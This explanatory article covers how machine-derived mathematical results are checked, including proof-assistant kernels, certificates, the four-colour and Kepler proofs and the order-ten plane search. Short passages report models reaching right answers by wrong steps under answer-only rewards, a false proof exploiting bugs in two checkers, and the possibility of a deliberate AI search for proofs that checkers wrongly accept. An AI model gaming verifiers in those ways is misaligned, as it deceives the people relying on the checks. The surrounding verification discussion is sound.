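# Checking a scientific result produced by a machine before trusting the reasoning behind it

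## What checking a machine's result involves

A machine-derived result is a theorem, formula, measurement or finding whose decisive steps a computer program or an AI system carried out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

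Checking a result like this involves three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the published argument establishes it, and whether the success shows that the system reasons soundly. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

A true claim can rest on a bad argument. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams reported that he had confirmed gravitational redshift, the stretching of light as it climbs out of a strong gravitational field, which general relativity predicts. The redshift is real, but his measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) recount in their review, *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Programs have checked every step of the Claude-assisted argument for the Riemann hypothesis, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it, according to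 IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Judging whether the system's reasoning was sound is harder still. Reasoning is sound when its steps support the conclusion, but a correct answer can also come from recall, luck or a flawed argument. A valid proof shows that its steps are good, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system found them, how much a person steered it, or what the same system would do on another task. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that AI models can solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

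### Kinds of check

Recomputation means calculating the same quantity again with different code, a different method or different hardware. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and reports 4,950. Running it again gives the same answer, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 5,050. Someone then inspects the program and finds that its loop stops at 99. The rerun could not reveal this error because it used the same faulty loop, which the formula does not need. Independent verification means a check by people, tools or data that do not share the original work's likely sources of error.

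Recomputation reuses the original input, so it cannot catch a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument. To catch those, somebody has to try to replicate the result by preparing a fresh sample, taking new readings, and seeing whether the effect comes back. Cornelio and colleagues cite early claims about arsenic-based life forms, which collapsed after years of wasted effort because the results would not replicate. They also mention reports of new catalytic activity that nobody could reproduce because the chemists had miscalculated their reagent ratios. In principle, a recomputation on paper could have found that arithmetic mistake before anyone repeated the experiment.

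In peer scrutiny, other specialists read the paper, either as journal referees or after publication. They can ask questions no program was set up to ask, such as whether the result is new or whether the authors answered the question they started with, but they also get tired and skip steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and a sign error has since forced the retraction of three of them. Whether a referee catches such an error depends on how many of the lines they work through.

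A certificate is data published with a result that lets a simple program confirm it without repeating the search that found it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap grows very quickly with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method would find them on an ordinary computer in any useful time, but multiplying them together is still almost instantaneous.

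A certificate is useful because the checker doesn't need to trust the searcher. Multiplying the proposed factors of a number confirms the factorization even if they came from a buggy program or a guess. For the same reason, a certificate is little evidence of how good the search was. Some claims also have no obvious certificate. If a program reports that it looked through billions of cases and found nothing, the natural evidence is the whole search, so the natural way to check the result is to repeat it.

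### The proof assistant and its kernel

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Coq or HOL Light, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and earlier steps. Writing a statement or proof in its language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it.

Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how Lean handles a proof in two stages. First, Lean runs a script of commands, written by a person or an AI system, to build a proof object, a fully explicit version of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. Lean then passes the proof object to the kernel, the small part of the program that does the final checking. For example, the kernel can check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by unfolding the definition of addition until both sides become the same expression, the number reached from zero by counting up four times. The kernel rejects the same proof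 for 2 + 2 = 5 because the two sides unfold to different expressions.

The steps before the kernel don't need to be reliable. A language model can submit thousands of bad scripts to Lean, and they will fail. The proof object serves as a certificate that anyone can export to a file and recheck with a separately written program on another machine. Andrew Sutherland of MIT put such a file online for the Riemann proof, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers strongly recommend using several outside checkers because trusting a single piece of software is risky.

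The kernel checks only the statement it is given. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a short example. It defines FermatsLastTheorem as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false, and is not Fermat's theorem, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it does not compare a definition's name with its content.

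In this example, the mistake would be noticed because every attempt to prove a false statement would fail. A misstatement that happens to be true and easier to prove than the original is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed. Lean's conventions can lead to such mistakes. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, and for natural numbers 0 − 1 also equals 0. Both conventions are convenient and harmless to someone who knows them, but a reader who assumes the minus sign has its usual meaning can misunderstand a theorem.

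A formalisation is faithful if it means the same as the ordinary-language statement or argument it stands for, and somebody has to judge that by reading. This is easy for a short statement, but for others it is a serious job. Buzzard points to a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry, where about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final statement means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that people had written and vetted before there was any proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work.

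Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily believe that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

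### How much a passed check is worth

Few checks are conclusive, so one needs a way to say how far a pass should move a reasonable person. The standard rule comes from probability theory:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{passes the check} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{passes the check} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

The prior odds are the odds that the result is sound before the check, and the posterior odds are those after it. The fraction is the rate at which sound results pass the check divided by the rate at which unsound ones do. If unsound results pass as often as sound ones, the fraction is 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged, however demanding it looks.

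Suppose a result seems as likely to be sound as not, so the odds that it is sound are 1:1, and that 90% of sound results and 30% of unsound results pass a check. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which brings them to 3:1, or a 75% probability that the result is sound. A second check with the same pass rates, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9:1, or 90%. If the second check merely repeats the first, any result that passed once will pass again, sound or unsound, so the second pass multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 75%.

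Most second checks probably fall between these extremes. If 60% of the unsound results that passed the first check also pass the second, while sound ones still pass at 90%, the second fraction is 1.5, the odds are 4.5:1, and the probability is about 82%. The value of a second check therefore depends on how well it catches the mistakes that the first one missed.

In the summer of 2026, a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported that part of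 the code from the kernel, so its agreement with the kernel provided no extra assurance on this point.

De Moura is somewhat reassured that the false proof needed two distinct bugs. For ordinary mistakes he is right, because an accidental error is very unlikely to trigger a bug in each of two separate programs. Using two programs gives less protection against a person or AI system that deliberately looks for a proof both will wrongly accept, because the search selects cases where both checks fail. Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without instructions to do so.

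The same check can also provide much stronger evidence on one of the three questions than on another. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that they are factors of 8,051. It is much weaker evidence that the program that supplied them can factor numbers, because a program that looked them up in a table would also pass. Much of the disagreement over AI results is about how easily an unsound process could have produced something that passes.

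A machine can produce a correct result by recalling earlier work. In 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) the model had searched the internet and reproduced existing, little-noticed solution attempts. This will show up in a check of the answers' provenance, but not in a check of whether they are correct. Provenance is the record of what data, hints and earlier work a system had when it produced a result.

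Luck matters more when a system can easily try again, as AI systems can. Suppose a system makes five independent attempts, and its maker publishes one that passed the earlier check, which 30% of unsound results pass. An unsound process has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of at least one pass, while a sound process is almost certain to get one. The ratio of the sound process's chance to the unsound one's drops from 3 to about 1.2. Starting from even odds, the published pass therefore raises the probability that the process is sound to only about 55%, rather than 75%. A reader who doesn't know about the other four attempts can't correct for them.

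A lenient check lets through answers that rest on bad arguments. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Cornelio and colleagues object that this leaves the steps untested, and that models do reach correct answers through incorrect steps. They also cite experiments in which benchmark scores improved even when the training rewards were random or penalised correct answers. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that training has taught a model to reason better.

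Finally, the system may have answered a different question. Spektrum also reports that an AI system solved Erdős problem 124 in late 2025 with a proof that a proof checker accepted. The problem existed in two versions, and the system had solved the easier one.

An incentive to reach a particular answer, such as a reward in training or a commercial gain for the maker, can make any of these more likely.

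### More results than people can check

Cornelio and colleagues argue that AI has made candidate results easy to produce, while checking them still depends on slow, manual work by experts, so verification has become the bottleneck of discovery. One of their examples is symbolic regression, in which a program searches for formulas that fit a set of data. These programs now produce many formulas quickly, and someone then has to work out which are scientifically meaningful and which merely fit the data. Their diagram of the bottleneck labels the flows "many" and "few" without giving numbers, so the argument is more a plausible description than a measurement.

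About a month after OpenAI released the 722 papers, Buzzard wrote that for many of them nobody had yet systematically done the tests he recommends for Lean code. He had no reason to think the code would fail, and people could have tested it but hadn't got round to it.

Checking can also take more computing power than the checker has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He therefore depended on the proof's maker for the means to check it, although that doesn't make the check wrong.

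The large number of candidates also affects how likely a result that passes a check is to be sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are sound. The same check as before would pass 90 of the sound results and 270 of the unsound ones, so only a quarter of the results that pass would be sound. If easier generation lowers the share of sound candidates, a check that was adequate for the work of careful specialists will no longer be adequate, and journals and readers will need stricter checks when they have the least time for them.

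Cornelio and colleagues want to automate more of the checking. In mathematics, software can already check the steps of a proof, though a person still has to read the statement being proved. The Lean community checked the Riemann proof in about a day, although no person could have refereed it line by line. The review concedes that the natural sciences face a more basic obstacle. They have no agreed set of axioms for a kernel to start from, since quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other, and translating a scientific problem into formal language can introduce errors.

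## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two countries that share a stretch of border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, after noticing that he needed only four colours for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using calculations too long to check by hand. The theorem was the first long-standing mathematical problem solved with a computer program, and mathematicians went on checking the result for almost thirty years.

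### Kempe's proof of 1879

Mathematicians had accepted a proof of this theorem before. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister and former student of the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published one that needed no computer. As Wilson (2016) describes in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours would be enough for any map with fewer. He showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If the smallest five-colour map could not contain such a country, then no map would need five colours.

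This is easy for a country with three neighbours. With that country removed, the smaller map can be coloured with four colours. The neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country.

The missing country may have four neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it, which leaves no colour for it. Kempe took the red neighbour and every country reachable from it through red and green countries only, and swapped red and green throughout that group. The colouring stays valid, and if the group did not include the green neighbour, red is now free. If it did, a chain of red and green countries separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the chain frees one of those colours instead.

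With five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. Each is harmless alone, but one swap can break up the chain that the other depends on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 and kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe's conclusion was true and any mathematician could read his proof, yet the gap went undetected for eleven years.

### How the 1976 proof works

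Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced his single countries with configurations, which are groups of adjoining countries. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that might be a smallest map that needs five colours contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. An unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible therefore proves the theorem. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but he had not shown that a country with five neighbours is reducible.

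Appel and Haken constructed unavoidable sets using discharging, a method devised by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Each country with k neighbours is given a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Moving charge from one country to another does not change the total, so at least one country always ends up with a positive charge.

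Wilson illustrates the method with a result from 1904. If every country has at least five neighbours, the map contains either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose such a map contains neither. Every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven sides. Moving one-fifth of a unit of charge from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours brings the pentagons to 0 and leaves the hexagons at 0. A heptagon starts at −1 and would need six pentagons among its seven neighbours to become positive, but two of those six would have to be adjacent. An octagon starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and larger countries stay further below zero. No country ends with positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

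Those two configurations are not reducible, so they don't prove the theorem. Appel and Haken needed 487 discharging rules to find a set that does, and they worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand.

The computer tested whether configurations were reducible. One of the simplest is the Birkhoff diamond, four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the four pentagons, and Kempe's colour swaps turn each of the other fifteen into one that does, so the diamond is reducible. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size in the proof, has 199,291 such colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

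Appel and Haken reported using a total of 1,200 hours on three computers. The first version of their proof had 1,936 configurations. The published version had 1,482, because they had removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one. They later reduced the number to 1,405.

An earlier attempt to prove the four-colour theorem failed because it rested on a single calculation that turned out to be wrong. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration, the "horseshoe", passed a certain test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it as one he had already listed as passing. Shimamoto asked for a recheck, and while rumours of a proof spread, a 26-hour computer run showed that the horseshoe failed. Appel and Haken's proof was less fragile because when a configuration took too long to test,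 they replaced it with others.

### Checking the 1976 proof

Appel and Haken's children helped with the first check. Laurel Appel read 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken saw this as evidence of the proof's "incredible stability", since a faulty configuration was easy to replace. That is reassuring about isolated mistakes, but a bug in the reducibility program could give wrong answers for many configurations at once.

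Finding a bug of that kind required a different program, and the referees used one. Although the authors had chosen the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* partly so that they could suggest referees, the referee for the reducibility part, Frank Allaire, was well able to find an error and had more reason than most to hope for one. He had better methods for testing reducibility than the authors did, and had expected to finish his own proof within months.

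Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier taking him through the argument step by step and answering his questions. This check was less independent, because a referee who learns an argument from its author can easily pick up the author's oversights.

Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, later checked some of the details himself and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. By the early 1980s there were rumours of a major error, which Wilson thinks probably grew out of Schmidt's discovery. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article, and in 1989 they published a book that gave more details and corrected every error found by then. Wilson knows of no significant errors apart from the mistake Schmidt found, a drawing error in one configuration and a few misprints.

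In 1994, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas were still uneasy about the proof of the four-colour theorem. The discharging worried them more than the computing, because it was a very long hand calculation that nobody had independently checked in full. They tried to check it, gave up after a week, and spent a year building a new proof instead. It has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Both halves of the argument use programs, which anyone can rerun on a home computer in a few hours.

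The new proof of the four-colour theorem was good evidence that the theorem is true, because it used different configurations, rules and code from the 1976 proof. It was weaker evidence that the 1976 argument is correct in detail, since a new proof can succeed whether or not the old one has a gap. Both proofs also use Kempe's general strategy, so any error in it would affect both.

The computer scientist Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining room for error in September 2004, when he completed a formal version of the 1994 argument in the proof assistant Coq. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, he identifies two weaknesses that this eliminated. People had checked by hand both the combinatorial arguments and whether the computer programs calculated what those arguments required. Gonthier wrote the programs inside Coq and proved them correct, so Coq checked both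 the theorem and its link to the programs.

Of the some 60,000 lines in Gonthier's proof, a reader has to examine only about 30 that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. If these definitions didn't require each country to be in one piece, for example, some maps would need more than four colours and the theorem would be false. The result also depends on the processor, the operating system, Coq and a compiler working properly, but these are general-purpose tools that many other people test every day, unlike a program written for one proof.

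### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the face-centred cubic packing, which greengrocers use to stack oranges. It fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that is similar in outline to the four-colour proof. A denser packing would have to contain a certain kind of cluster of balls. A computer lists the patterns that such a cluster could form, and further calculations eliminate each one.

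The full proof did not appear until 2006. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) attributes the delay to the difficulty of refereeing it. The paper quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who wrote that the reviewers checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and became strongly convinced of the approach. But the reviewers could not reliably check every step, and the proof was published without their complete certification.

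Spot checks like these are better evidence about the general quality of a proof than about whether it is valid. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, a referee who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. If every step is necessary, that error leaves the theorem unproved.

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalise the entire proof, both text and calculations. It finished in 2014. The team did most of the work in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and one part in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

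#### What Flyspeck checked

The proof has three computational components. The one that requires the most computation is a collection of inequalities about angles, lengths and volumes, which the team split into more than 23,000 smaller ones. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so it can get a close comparison wrong. Flyspeck instead used interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the true value.

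For example, suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. Bounding x and arctan x separately shows only that the difference is between −0.11 and 1.22, so it could still be negative. A sharper method that also uses the function's rate of change gives bounds of 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the inequality. HOL Light had to prove every arithmetic operation as a theorem, so checking the inequalities in the Kepler proof took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run on different machines at Radboud University took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. This is good evidence against a hardware fault, but a bug in the verification software would probably have affected both runs.

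Another component consists of 43,078 linear programs, which are systems of simple inequalities that the team had to show have no solution. Here the proof uses certificates. Take this system, which comes from one of the team's own examples:

$$x - 1.42y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

Multiplying the middle inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is at most about 4.82, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The multiplier 1.42 is the certificate. Flyspeck used ordinary, imprecise software to search for multipliers, adjusted them until they worked exactly, and used HOL Light to do the additions. Checking all 43,078 systems took about 15 hours.

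The remaining component is the list of possible patterns, which contains 18,762 graphs, or networks of points and lines. Checking in Isabelle that the list was complete meant going through about two billion intermediate and final graphs. Constructing a formal proof for each would have taken far too long, so Isabelle translated the definitions into an ordinary program, ran it, and accepted the result. The calculation took a few hours, but trusting the result also requires trusting the translation and the software that ran the program.

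#### What it found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text. Hales and five colleagues had already described and repaired it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The formalisation also exposed a bug in the original program for listing graphs. The 1998 calculation did not trigger the bug, so its output was correct, but the bug made the program miss two graphs in an early draft of the new proof. Rerunning the 1998 calculation would not have revealed it.

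Flyspeck verified a new version of the proof that Hales had written for the project, not the 1998 original. The new version divides up space differently and gives more of the work to computers. Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. As with Robertson and his co-authors' proof, the strongest check came with a new argument for the same theorem.

The statement that they proved is about balls of radius 1. For every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

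$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

of the balls' centres. This looks unlike Kepler's claim, so a reader has to connect them. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball. Dividing the bound by r³ therefore gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, apart from balls that stick out at the edge, and both that effect and c/r vanish as r grows. The team also proved some basic facts about their definitions of π, square roots and distance, as evidence that these mean what a reader would expect.

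The plan in 2009 was to do the whole proof in a single proof assistant, but someone had to translate the statement of the graph result from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues consider this translation their greatest vulnerability to error. They also proved the inequalities in many separate sessions and combined the results using a modified version of HOL Light that accepts theorems proved elsewhere. An auditor needs to check both the translation and the way the sessions were combined. The team quotes Mark Adams, who advises auditors of formal proofs to assume malicious intent rather than innocent error.

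### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" that accepting Appel and Haken's work changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be surveyable, which means that a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows.
2. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility calculations, and nobody could.
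3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because a computer carried them out, and their grounds for trusting the computer are empirical.
4. The proof therefore has a gap, which what he calls "a well-thought-out experiment" fills.

Tymoczko thought that anyone who regards the four-colour theorem as proved has to accept that some mathematical knowledge rests partly on experience. He did not doubt the theorem itself. The debate that followed drew on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, as Secco and Pereira (2017) describe.

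In a 1980 reply, Paul Teller rejected the first premise. He held that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Kempe's paper gives Teller some support, because mathematicians could survey it even though it was not a proof.

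Edward Swart, who had worked on the four-colour problem with Allaire, objected to the contrast between computers and people. He pointed out that people get tired, lose concentration and make slips, while computers do not get tired, so a long hand calculation is no safer than a routine one by machine. He was right about fatigue, but a computer's result still needs to be checked by different means.

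In 1998, Tyler Burge questioned whether relying on a machine means that a person has only empirical grounds for believing a theorem. In his view, the computer's physical workings let someone learn the theorem, much as eyesight lets someone read a proof, but they aren't part of the person's justification. Even if he is right, a specific reason to doubt the machine would undermine that justification, so programs still need to be checked.

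#### Acceptance as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, questioned whether proofs produce certainty. They saw a proof as a message from one mathematician to others, who hear it, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem if it holds up through this process, and mathematicians, not formal logic, correct the errors. Kempe's mistake is one of their examples.

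In another example, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the American result. Nobody had found the mistake, but the new proof shifted opinion, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

De Millo and his co-authors were mainly criticising the formal verification of computer programs. They argued that nobody would read such long and tedious verifications, so the verifications could never go through the social process, and people would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They also thought it impossible to verify any system large enough to do real work. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport granted that they had made some excellent observations, but objected that they had compared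 a sensible engineering approach with only the most naive version of verification.

The prediction about real systems was wrong. Researchers have since verified a compiler for the programming language C and the core of an operating system, and Hales and colleagues compare Flyspeck with these projects in size. The claim that unread verifications cannot earn trust also looks weak. People do not read the 60,000 lines of Gonthier's proof, but they can read its definitions, test Coq on other problems and run the proof again. The Flyspeck team exported the main part of their proof and replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. Much of the social process has moved from individual proofs to the tools and definitions that many proofs share.

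De Millo and colleagues also raised an objection that formalisation cannot remove. The requirement for a program starts as an informal idea, so somebody has to judge informally whether the formal version matches it. Similarly, somebody has to judge whether the formalisation of a theorem is faithful. Gonthier reduced what must be judged to about 230 lines, and Flyspeck reduced it to a short statement, its definitions and the translation between proof assistants.

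Formalisation did not make the proofs surveyable either. It answered the practical worry behind Tymoczko's argument, that nobody could rule out a mistake in the programs or the hand calculations, but mathematicians still rely on a machine for steps they have not followed. Someone who accepts Tymoczko's first premise has as much reason to call Gonthier's result an experiment as Appel and Haken's, although Gonthier's was much better controlled.

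Some critics wanted an explanation more than reassurance. The mathematician Ian Stewart, whom Wilson quotes, complained that the 1976 proof makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because it gives no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood", though he had helped find the shorter proof. Casselman (2008), discussing Gonthier's work in *About the Cover*, remarks that formalising a proof can make it clearer to people. But clearer steps do not supply the reason Stewart found missing, and Lipton was still asking in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) whether there is a proof that a person can check.

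Such a proof would probably need a new idea. Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map in which every known reducible configuration has a ring of at least 12 countries. Any proof that follows Appel and Haken's plan must therefore handle a ring at least that large, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings.

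## The projective plane of order ten: repeating a computer search

A finite projective plane is a finite set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points, every point lies on n + 1 lines, and there are n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane of order ten would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line.

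Mathematicians can construct a projective plane whenever the order is a prime power, such as 7, 8 or 9, and theory rules out order 6. That left ten as the smallest order in doubt. Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, searched for a plane of this order by computer and reported that none exists. A negative result like this is hard to check, because a program that accidentally skips part of the search also finds nothing.

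### From codewords to a search

A table of 0s and 1s can represent a plane of order ten. Each row is a line, each column is a point, and a 1 means that the point lies on the line. Every row has eleven 1s, and any two rows share a 1 in exactly one column. There are far too many possible tables to check them all, so Lam's team used results from the theory of error-correcting codes to narrow the search.

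Adding rows of the table, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, produces a codeword. Its weight is the number of 1s in it. Adding two rows gives a codeword of weight 20, because each line has 11 points and the point they share cancels out.

By 1970 researchers had noticed that the numbers of codewords of weights 12, 15 and 16 determine the number of codewords of every other weight. Computer searches, the last of which finished in 1985, found that all three numbers are zero. A plane of order ten must therefore have exactly 24,675 codewords of weight 19, so the plane cannot exist if no codeword of that weight can occur.

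A codeword of weight 19 corresponds to a set of 19 points, with six lines containing five of these points each, 37 lines containing three, and the other 68 containing one. There are 66 essentially different ways to arrange the 19 points on the six lines, and theory eliminates 21 of them. For each of the remaining 45 cases, the program added the 37 lines in every possible way. This gave 639,624 partial tables, which Lam and colleagues called A2s. The program then tried to extend each A2 to a full table by filling in further columns, one block at a time. The most any attempt completed was four blocks.

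The 37 easier cases took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780 minicomputer. The eight hardest took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer, which the Institute for Defense Analyses let the team use when it was otherwise idle.

### Could a hardware error have hidden a plane?

The CRAY-1A reportedly made an undetected error about once every thousand hours, so Lam expected two or three during the search. A typical error changed a random bit in memory, which could make the program lose a branch of the search unnoticed. The team discovered one error by chance when they reran the last 1,000 A2s after a breakdown and got different counts for the A2 just before the failure. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam asked how one should receive a proof that is "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors".

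Lam answered that the search would be unlikely to miss a plane if one existed. Each of the plane's 24,675 codewords of weight 19 gives an A2 from which the program should reach the plane. In the worst case they all give the same A2, and a single error there could hide the plane. But there were more than half a million A2s, so Lam put the chance of a random error affecting the right one at about one in half a million. If the codewords give two or more different A2s, which he thought more likely, errors would have to affect all of them to hide the plane.

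That estimate is a little optimistic. Only 296,358 of the A2s ran on the CRAY, and a long run is more exposed to errors than a short one. If there were three errors, the chance that at least one hit a particular A2 would be about one in 100,000 for an A2 of average length and about one in 1,000 for one that took a hundred times as long. Even then, the error would probably miss the branch that leads to the plane. So Lam's argument works well for random errors.

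It does not work for programming mistakes, which can remove many A2s at once, including every one that leads to a plane. To guard against these, the team generated the 66 starting arrangements with two different programs, checked them by hand, and compared the main program with a simpler, slower one on a few selected A2s. They found no discrepancy, but still described the result as experimental and hoped that somebody would verify it independently.

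### Three searches and three different counts

In a 2011 master's thesis at Carleton University, D. J. Roy described a new search that used about 35,000 hours on desktop computers and also found no plane. He did not repeat the search for codewords of weight 12 because his argument did not need it.

Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, did the search differently, by translating it into Boolean logic. They used a true-or-false variable for each entry in the table and a rule to exclude each impossible case, such as two lines sharing two points. They gave the rules to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for a way to satisfy all the rules at once. If there is no way to do so, the solver can write out a proof of this, which serves as a certificate for a search that found nothing.

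The main set of these certificates came to about 110 tebibytes, and checking it took about 33,000 core-hours, roughly twice as long as the search.

All three searches agreed that there were 66 starting arrangements, but they disagreed about the number of A2s. In 37 of the 45 cases, Bright and colleagues got the same number as Lam's team. The other eight were:

| Case | 1989 count | 2020 count | Difference in 1989 count |
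|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 | +338 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 | +331 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 | −2,082 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 | +62 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 | +505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 | +760 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 | +141 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 | +494 |

The totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by less than 0.1%, but only because most of the differences cancel out. Roy's total matched neither, and he did not give separate counts for each case.

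An extra A2 only wastes computing time, but a missing one could make the search miss a plane, since the program never tries to extend it. If the 1989 count for case 16 reflects what the program searched, it missed at least 2,082 A2s. If all of a plane's codewords gave the same A2, and that A2 was as likely as any other to be missing, the chance of overlooking the plane would be about one in 300, far higher than Lam's figure for a hardware error.

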